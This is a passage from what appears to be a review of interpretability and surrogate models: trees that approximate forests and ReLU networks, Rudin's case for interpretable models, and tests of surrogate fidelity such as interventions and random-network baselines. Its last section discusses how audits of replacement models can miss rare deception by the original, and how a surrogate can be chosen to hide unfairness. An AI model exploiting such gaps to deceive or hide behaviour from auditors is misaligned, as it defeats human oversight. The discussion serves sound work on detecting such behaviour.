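Vidal and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest tree that exactly matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a tree matches a forest is NP-hard. On breast cancer data, finding the exact tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version of the algorithm still matches the forest exactly but produces trees about 20% larger.

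Later work keeps the forest but makes it smaller. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that removes some trees and reweights the others without changing the forest's output on any input. It searches for an input on which the original and smaller forests disagree, adjusts the weights to remove the disagreement, and repeats until it finds none. In 2026, one group required the forests to match only on inputs that resemble real data, and another required a match only when the original forest was also confident about such an input. Both changes allow smaller forests, but people would still have to combine the votes of several trees.

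### Writing a network as a tree

A ReLU network also has an exactly equivalent tree, because it computes one affine formula for each pattern of on and off units. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to build the tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that one exists for every feedforward ReLU network. The tree tests whether each hidden unit is on. For a unit in the first layer, the test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Tests for later layers do the same, but their weights depend on which earlier units are on. Each leaf holds the affine formula for its pattern.

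A network with n hidden units gives a tree of depth n with up to 2ⁿ leaves, so 64 units allow about 18 billion billion. Many of these leaves are impossible to reach. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units, using a variant of ReLU, to compute x² from x. Its tree had 16 leaves, but some required x to be, for example, both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing the impossible branches left five:

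| Range of x | Network's output |
| --- | --- |
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This describes the network completely and is short enough for a reader to see the network's faults. Aytekin points out that the ranges are lopsided, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetrical. The formulas also give negative outputs for x between about −0.12 and 0.21, although a square is never negative.

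Larger networks have far too many leaves for this. In *On the number of linear regions in a Rectified Network*, Montens counted the reachable leaves for small trained networks. With n hidden units, the count grew roughly as 0.35 × n^2.2 for two inputs and 0.03 × n^4.21 for four. For 20 hidden units, these formulas give about 250 and 9,000 leaves, compared with a maximum of about a million. The exponent rises with the number of inputs, and Montens derives an expected count of roughly nᵏ / k! for k inputs when n is much larger than k. For a bank network with 40 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, this gives about 10⁷² leaves.

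Nearly all of those leaves would be empty, since there are fewer than 10¹⁰ people. But the path for one applicant could still have 1,000 tests, each on a weighted sum of forty facts. With a single hidden layer, the network has only about 42,000 numbers, because the tree's leaves share weights. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, likewise show that M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Writing out such a tree in full makes the model far larger and no easier to follow.

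There is also no known quick way to tell whether a given network is simple. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region.

### How deep an approximate tree must be

People will usually accept some disagreement in return for a smaller tree. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study how deep the tree must then be. They take a target with yes-or-no outputs, such as the bank's network, and a class of simple tests that the tree may use. The tree may disagree with the target on at most a share ε of inputs, so its fidelity is at least 1 − ε. They then define three terms:

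- The target is approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every ε above zero, some finite tree is accurate enough.
- It is interpretable if there is also a depth limit that depends only on ε and works for every distribution once ε is small enough. How small is small enough may vary with the distribution.
- It is uniformly interpretable if the limit works for every distribution and every ε.

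Their main result requires the class of tests to have a bounded VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the tests can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are points on a flat surface, and each test answers "yes" on one side of a straight line. Such tests can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but they can't produce every labelling of any four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of these tests is therefore 3, and for tests on weighted sums of forty facts it is 41.

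For such tests, Bressan and colleagues prove that only three outcomes are possible: trees cannot approximate the target arbitrarily well, they can but with no general limit on depth, or they can with a single fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every ε. This rules out a depth that grows slowly as people demand more fidelity, for example by a few tests each time ε halves.

The outcomes are easiest to see when the target is a disc of radius 1, with "yes" inside and "no" outside:

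| Permitted tests | Where the data can lie | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal position only | Anywhere | Trees cannot approximate the disc |
| Any straight line | Anywhere | Trees can approximate it, with no general depth limit |
| Any straight line | Anywhere except a gap around the disc | One fixed depth is enough |

A tree that tests only horizontal position gives the same label to the disc's centre and to a point directly above it, outside the disc. If half the data lies at each of these points, every such tree is wrong on half the data.

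A tree that can split the data along any straight line can surround the disc with a polygon. If the data lies 0.1 inside and 0.1 outside the circle, a regular polygon needs 6 sides to separate the two groups. At a distance of 0.01 it needs 16 sides, and at 0.001 it needs 50. No fixed number of lines is enough for all such data. Each line crosses the circle at most twice, and between crossings the tree gives the same answer just inside the circle as just outside. If the data is close enough to the circle, with half on each side, the tree is wrong on nearly half of it.

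If no data lies between radius 1 and radius 1.1, a tree of depth 4 is enough to make no mistakes, wherever else the data lies. An octagon drawn around the disc fits inside this gap, since its corners are only 1.082 from the centre. Three tests find which eighth of the plane a point is in, and a fourth checks whether the point is beyond the octagon's side in that eighth.

The depth of tree needed to match the bank's network likewise depends on the permitted tests. If a test can use any weighted sum of the facts, the exact tree needs only one more test at each leaf to turn the network's score into a decision. A tree of some fixed depth can therefore match any given ReLU classifier on all data, but for 1,000 hidden units that depth could be 1,001. Tests on one fact at a time are easier to read, but trees that use them have no general depth limit. If the network approves applicants according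 to a weighted sum of debts and years in the job, the boundary is a sloping line, which the tree has to approximate with horizontal and vertical steps. The closer the applicants are to the line, the more steps it needs.

### Why there is nothing in between

The proof starts from an error rate slightly better than guessing, say 40%. Either a single depth achieves this on every distribution, or no single depth does.

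Suppose that for every depth, there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth are wrong more than 40% of the time. Then for any proposed depth limit as a function of the error ε, we can build a mixed distribution on which it fails. Half of the data comes from a distribution on which every tree within the limit for ε = 20% has more than 40% error. A quarter comes from a distribution chosen in the same way for ε = 10%, and so on. A tree with 20% error on the mixture can have at most 40% error on the first half, so it must be deeper than the limit allows. The same happens at 10%, 5% and every later step, so no depth limit holds for all distributions.

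Now suppose trees of some fixed depth can get 60% of cases right on any distribution. Consider a game in which one player picks an input and the other tries to pick a tree of that depth that is right on it. However the first player randomises, some tree is right at least 60% of the time. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the second player can therefore pick trees at random in a way that is right at least 60% of the time on every input. A majority vote among enough of these trees is right on every input, and a fixed number is enough because the VC dimension is bounded.

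The vote becomes a single tree if we attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then label each final leaf with the majority answer. The single tree's depth is the number of trees in the vote times the depth of each, and neither factor depends on the distribution or on ε. This argument covers only a finite sample of inputs. Extending it to a whole distribution with an error of at most ε requires the VC dimension again.

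The fixed depth can be very large. Stacking 101 trees of depth 3 gives a depth of 303. For tests without a bounded VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove a limit that grows slowly with fidelity, and they leave open whether a fixed depth would do:

depth ≤ d / (2γ²) × ln(1 / (2ε))

Here d is the depth that beats guessing, and γ is the margin. With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the limit is about 587 tests. These are worst-case guarantees, and real trees may need far fewer tests.

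Bressan and colleagues do not address how to find the tree, or how much data and computation that would take. Even when the depth is fixed, the best tree of that depth can change with ε or with the distribution. Their theorem can show that a depth limit exists, but the bank's analysts would still have to search for a tree and measure its fidelity.

### Whether to keep the opaque model

If the search finds a small, accurate tree, the bank may no longer need its network. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so people could use the explanation alone. The bound that links accuracy and fidelity extends this argument to imperfect copies. If the tree is as accurate as the network but its predictions differ for some applicants, the bank can switch to the tree without losing accuracy, and the tree's rules become the real reasons for every decision. If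 the tree is less accurate, its predictions must sometimes differ from the network's, and its explanations in those cases are for decisions the network didn't make.

Rudin thinks such a gap is uncommon for data made up of meaningful facts, such as age or number of missed payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

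Interpretable models can be harder to train. Rudin's own approach minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of cases. Finding the best rule list is also computationally hard in general, but an algorithm called CORELS found the provably best one for the COMPAS data in under a minute.

Rudin suggests that the law could ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

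### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for why simple models do so well is that most datasets allow a great many good models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose training loss is at most

loss of the best model + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. If 300 of 10,000 possible models are within the tolerance, the ratio is 3%.

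The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Suppose 300 of 10,000 models are good, 100 of the 10,000 are simple, and simple models are as likely as any others to be good. The chance that none of the simple models is good is then about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%. But simple models could be worse than average, so to prove that a good simple model exists, Semenova and colleagues need assumptions about how well the simple class approximates the larger one.

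The Rashomon set is often difficult to measure directly, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the set is probably large, and searching for a simple model is likely to be worthwhile. They also tracked the Rashomon ratio on 52 datasets while allowing deeper trees or more complicated formulas. In every case, the best model's error fell at first while the ratio stayed about the same or grew, then levelled off while the ratio shrank. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

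Newer algorithms make the search easier. Vidal and Ferry describe SPLIT (2025), which optimises the upper levels of a tree exactly and uses the ordinary step-by-step method near the leaves. It gets close to the best possible tree much faster than a full search. PRAXIS (2026) finds a large share of the nearly optimal trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than listing them all. A bank could then choose from these trees one that its loan officers find sensible.

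### Replies to Rudin

Even if a good simple model exists, a teacher may help to find it. TREPAN's trees and ProfWeight's factory tree were more accurate than ordinary trees grown without a teacher. Rudin accepts that black boxes can be useful during development, for example to show what accuracy is achievable. On this view, the bank would use the network to train the tree and then discard the network. But better search algorithms weaken the case for a teacher, because a teacher helps partly by making up for the shortcomings of ordinary tree-growing.

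On some tasks, no known simple model is accurate enough. Vidal and Ferry, who generally favour interpretable models where possible, write that single trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, even when a solver has found the best one. Suh and Jha's logic networks (2026) were still much less accurate than their teachers after distillation. Craig and colleagues' local models (2026) were nearly as accurate as their teacher but needed it for every prediction, so the bank would have had to keep its network.

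Auditors also have to examine systems that they cannot replace. The defendants and journalists who questioned COMPAS could not replace it with a three-rule model, and an applicant the bank rejected last year needs to know why last year's model rejected them. An equally accurate tree would not answer that question, since equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals. A surrogate that is sometimes wrong can still help auditors find a fault, as Bastani and colleagues' tree did for the diabetes forest.

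Rudin's argument is harder to apply to images and language, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. For images, Rudin describes networks with a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. People can see which parts the network compared, but the earlier layers, which determine the similarity, are still those of an ordinary deep network.

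A complete description of a language model may have to be long because the model has memorised so much. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a billion unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2 to the power of a billion possible sets of answers, so any form of description that works for all of them, interpretable or not, needs about a billion bits, or 125 million characters of text. Several large language models perform about equally well, but this is evidence that a good small model exists only if small models are among those that do well.

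Individual behaviours can still have short descriptions. For example, Gao and colleagues found a small circuit that closes quotation marks, though they found it in a sparse model, and such models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones.

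## Testing whether the approximation explains the original

The bank's tree attributed rejections to new accounts when they depended on age. Measuring fidelity on the bank's past applicants would not have exposed this mistake, but other tests could have. The table lists these tests roughly from weakest to strongest, although a baseline can strengthen any of the others.

| Test | What the bank's analysts would do | A mistake it could catch |
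| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on familiar inputs | Compare the tree and the network on applicants like past ones | The tree leaves out a common reason for rejection |
| Agreement under distribution shift | Compare them on applicants from another country | The tree tests account length, but the network uses age |
| Agreement under interventions | Change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as the tree predicts | The network reaches the same decisions by different steps |
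| Comparison with a baseline | Repeat the procedure on a network with random weights | The procedure gives a good score whatever the network has learned |
| Prediction by people | Ask loan officers to predict the network's decisions with and without the tree | The tree is faithful, but people misread it |

### Agreement on familiar inputs

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on the weakest of these tests. It uses transcoders to look for circuits in four language models and finds no "extractive" circuits in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion weights. The transcoders might have missed them, so the researchers ran the replacement model and the original on 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The two models had the same most likely next token 98.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that poor transcoders cannot explain the missing circuits.

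That conclusion is too strong. High agreement rules out a badly broken replacement, but a replacement can choose the right token through different steps than the original. Fifty prompts is also a small sample, so a mechanism that matters on one prompt in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in it.

Agreement also depends on how it is measured. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, fitted linear surrogates to a network that assigns codes to hospital discharge summaries from a list of 8,922. For each code, the surrogates ranked patients almost exactly as the network did, with an average AUC of 0.980. But their yes-or-no predictions matched the network's much less closely, with an F1 score of only 0.416. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the surrogates' outputs not being proper probabilities.

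A stricter version of the test checks the explanations as well as the outputs. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduce the cost of using LIME on expensive language models such as GPT-4o, where explaining 50 answers takes about 50,000 queries and costs over $100. They explain a cheaper language model instead and apply the explanations to the expensive one. On up to 50 sample cases, they measure how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered versions of the input. They accept the cheaper model's explanations for a task only if, with 99% confidence, these are on average at least 90% as faithful as explanations fitted directly to the expensive model. They also skip any case where the two models give different answers. The method cut the cost by 88%. The cheaper model is also opaque, but the same check would work for an interpretable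 surrogate.

### Brackets that the simplified model had not met

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, which let them control exactly how test strings differed from the training strings. The 200,000 training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. Each transformer had two layers, with one attention head per layer, and had to predict closing brackets that came at least 10 positions after the matching opening ones.

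| Test strings | Transformers' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, but different types of bracket | 100% |
| New pattern, nested no deeper than in training | Nearly 100% |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% |

To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The first layer of these transformers computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer uses the depth to attend to the right bracket. For this, the second layer's attention head computes a list of numbers called a key for every position and another called a query for the current one. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways:

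- Projection keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering replaces each key or query with the average of a group of similar ones.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-matching position, instead of dividing it among several.

With the keys and queries projected onto four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, even though the original was still almost always right. Clustering gave a similar result.

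Friedman and colleagues suggest that these simplifications keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Knowing only whether the depth is odd or even is enough to tell depth 1 from depth 2 but not from depth 3, so a model that relies on it may close the wrong bracket in a deeper string. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

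One-hot attention was faithful on both familiar and new patterns, but on deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the original. On those strings, the original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention removes the attention to the others. Someone who studied the projected model would therefore expect the original to fail on strings it handles, and studying the one-hot model would lead them to expect success on some strings where the original fails.

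The researchers repeated the projection test on larger transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the originals less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was no lower on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. The gap between languages was largest where the model had to do something precise, such as repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

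Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might narrow these gaps. But projection keeps the features that vary most, so it can still discard one that varies little and is essential on difficult inputs.

### Distribution shift in larger models

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness on unfamiliar text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested them on web pages newer than the model's training data, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to elicit false answers. According to the researchers, a layer's activations on ordinary text vary mostly along certain directions, and the features' output vectors line up with these. Unfamiliar text shifts the activations towards other directions, which the same vectors represent less well. In a small test network,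 a sparse autoencoder's error grew steadily as the researchers made the inputs less familiar.

The repair rotates the output vectors towards the new directions and then refits them, without changing which features are active. The table shows the results on prompts designed to elicit false answers. The first measure is how much the model's output depends on the explanation's highest-ranked features, so higher is better. The second is how much the model's prediction loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, so lower is better.

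| Model and method | Effect of top features, before repair | After | Change in loss, before repair | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 0.737 | 0.963 | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 1.021 | 1.693 | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.065 | 0.060 |

The repair helped only slightly on the largest model. Lining up the directions alone was not enough, since rotating GPT-2's vectors without refitting them lowered the first measure from 0.74 to 0.44. The repair needs samples of the unfamiliar text, so it can improve an explanation after a shift but cannot help predict beforehand what the model will do.

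An explanation can appear to fail on new inputs only because the test is noisy. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests a circuit found on one version of a task against a circuit found on another version, using that second version for the test. It compares any shortfall with a noise floor, the difference that resampling the test cases can produce by itself. For one task version and model, the floor was about 122 percentage points. An empty circuit scored almost as well as the whole model in that case, so there was almost nothing to measure.

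### Why interventions need a restricted map

Interchange interventions, which swap an internal value between two inputs, test whether a network follows the steps of a simpler causal model. Geiger and colleagues chose in advance which part of their network should hold each of the causal model's variables. In an existing network, researchers have to search for each variable, which may be distributed over many neurons. They therefore train an invertible map that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between inputs, then convert the list back into activations with the inverse map.

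Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as necessary, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every output, each layer has some activations that produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers.

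A map can itself perform the algorithm's computation, as a small example shows. Suppose a network takes three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if x₂ differs from both x₁ and x₃. Its hidden layer only copies the inputs, and the output step does the rest of the computation. The causal model first computes S, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and T, which is 1 if x₂ and x₃ differ. It outputs 1 if S and T are both 1.

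No separate parts of the hidden layer hold S and T, since both depend on x₂. But a map can turn (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (S, T, x₂). Take the base input (0, 1, 1), for which the network outputs 0, and the source input (0, 0, 1), for which T is 1:

1. The map turns the base into S = 1, T = 0 and x₂ = 1.
2. We replace T with the source's value, 1.
3. The inverse map returns (0, 1, 0), the only inputs with S = 1, T = 1 and x₂ = 1.
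4. The network outputs 1, as the causal model does when S and T are both 1.

Copying x₃ from the source without the map would have left the base unchanged and given the wrong answer, 0. With the map, every possible swap matches, but only because the map computes S and T. Another map would make the same network match an algorithm that first checks whether x₁ and x₃ are equal.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They had Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The causal model had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map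 gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training. With linear maps, the match rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

Limiting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test somewhat meaningful again. A linear map could not compute S or T from the copied inputs, for example. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the restriction, and some small networks store information in nonlinear ways. Researchers who allow only linear maps could miss a variable that the network uses.

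Another remedy is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names not used in training, the match was poor. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new circumstances. If we think a child uses one general method to tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, we should expect the child to manage with arrows too. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help to predict whether a language model will handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

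Testing on new inputs does not expose every contrived map. The map in the three-input example would pass because its rule works for all eight possible inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses further safeguards. Each variable must have its own group of the system's parts, which would rule out that map because S and T share x₂. Researchers also test for causal influences that the map ignores, and change several variables at once to reveal interactions. According to the paper, even these safeguards do not eliminate contrived maps.

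### Comparison with a baseline

A surrogate's good score means more if a simpler model, or one that has learned nothing, scores badly. Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared their surrogate with a baseline of linear models of the same size, trained on the true medical codes. The surrogate's outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's, while the baseline's had a correlation of −0.20. The surrogate had therefore learned something specific to this network. However, the baseline was easy to beat because it also predicted the true codes poorly.

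Researchers can also test an explanation method by applying it to a different network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the few that would look significant by chance.

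The paper recommends treating every explanation as a surrogate and testing it statistically. Researchers first state which questions about the network the surrogate should answer, what form it may take, and how they will score its errors. For the bank, the questions might be what the network will decide for next month's applicants, the permitted surrogates might be trees of depth 3, and the score might be the share of the network's decisions that the tree predicts incorrectly. Questions can also be about interventions, so interchange intervention accuracy is a special case of this approach.

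Researchers then apply the same method to B networks that have the same design but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the method finds equally good explanations in networks with random weights, its success on the trained network is little evidence that it has found anything the network learned.

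The paper ran this test on probes, linear models that predict some property of a text from a layer's activations.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The final layers were clearly better |

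In the film-review test, every BERT layer did much better than guessing, so comparing the layers only with guessing would have made all of them look informative. The random networks also did well, probably because much of the information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The trained layers contain the information, but the probes do not show that training put it there. Researchers can answer narrower questions with other baselines, such as a network with only some of its layers randomised or a partly trained copy.

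Beating random networks does not make an explanation the only possible one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone is enough to reproduce the output on every ordinary input, so three circuits look perfect until someone intervenes:

| | Output on ordinary inputs | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
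| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who preferred the smallest circuit would choose one of the two wrong answers. The interventions to try are obvious in this case, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the candidate circuits. Until researchers find those interventions, they should report that several circuits fit the evidence equally well.

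### Whether people predict the model better

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help the person reading it. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and they can measure how much an explanation improves those predictions. The bank could ask loan officers to predict the network's decisions, give them the tree, and then ask them to predict its decisions for other applicants.

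Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a version of this test that rules out several ways of scoring well without understanding the model. The test never uses cases that people have already seen explained, because the explanation could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal first measure how well people predict the model after seeing examples without explanations, since the examples alone may teach them a lot. Half the test cases are ones the model gets wrong. Otherwise, a loan officer who correctly judged whether each applicant would repay would predict 90% of the decisions of a network with 90% accuracy. People must predict every case, so they cannot skip the ones that the explanation doesn't cover. Some questions are about what the model would do if an input changed.

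The evidence that explanations help is mixed. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during a training phase and watch both the model's predictions and the explanations change. When they later predicted the model's output on new texts, they did only slightly better than guessing, and access to explanations made no detectable difference. This was true even when the model was linear and could be explained exactly, so the result was not due to inaccurate explanations.

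Participants in Plumb and colleagues' house-price study did better, but they were comparing explanations of two networks and could see a new explanation after every change. Bastani and colleagues' students answered questions about surrogates accurately, but they did not have to predict the original model's output. A short tree that people consult during each decision may therefore help more than a list of important words that they have to learn from, but these studies differ in too many ways to show whether it does.

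Because such studies are slow, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) replaces the people with a second model, which has the same design as the original and learns to predict the original's outputs with the help of explanations. The paper cites evidence that the results correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But the second model might detect patterns in the explanations that no person would notice, so a good score would not show that loan officers could use the explanations.

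People can also predict a model correctly for the wrong reasons. Loan officers who thought the network rejected new accounts would predict its decisions well for the bank's usual applicants. The test would be much more informative with applicants for whom age and account length would lead to different decisions, or after a change to the network's internals.

### When a search of the replacement finds nothing

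These tests matter most when someone uses an approximation to argue that a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* discusses researchers who search a replacement model for "deception circuits" and find none. They can conclude only that they found no such circuit in the replacement. The original may produce the same outputs through different steps, including a deceptive one. The review calls this the proxy-fidelity problem.

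High average fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate captures a model's rare behaviour. If a model deceives its users on one prompt in 10,000, a surrogate that never deceives them could still agree with it on 99.99% of prompts. The person who supplies a surrogate may also not want it to be informative, and can choose a high-fidelity one that hides the model's unfairness.

The review proposes three remedies. The first is to treat the replacement model's features as variables in a causal model of the original, and run interchange interventions on both. This could expose shortcuts like the "Copenhagen" one, where erasing an intermediate value would affect the original but not the transcoder. The second is to penalise the replacement model during training whenever an intervention affects it differently from the original. The third is for theorists to look for a limit on how much two models'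 internal computations can differ at a given level of reconstruction error.

Intervening on the replacement's features can't reveal the deceptive mechanism if the replacement lacks it altogether, because there is no feature to swap. The mechanism's effects would be in the part of the original's activations that the replacement fails to reproduce. Researchers could test that part by copying it from the run on one input into the run on another, much as Gupta and colleagues tested the unassigned parts of their transformers. If the answer changes, the replacement is missing something that affects the answer.
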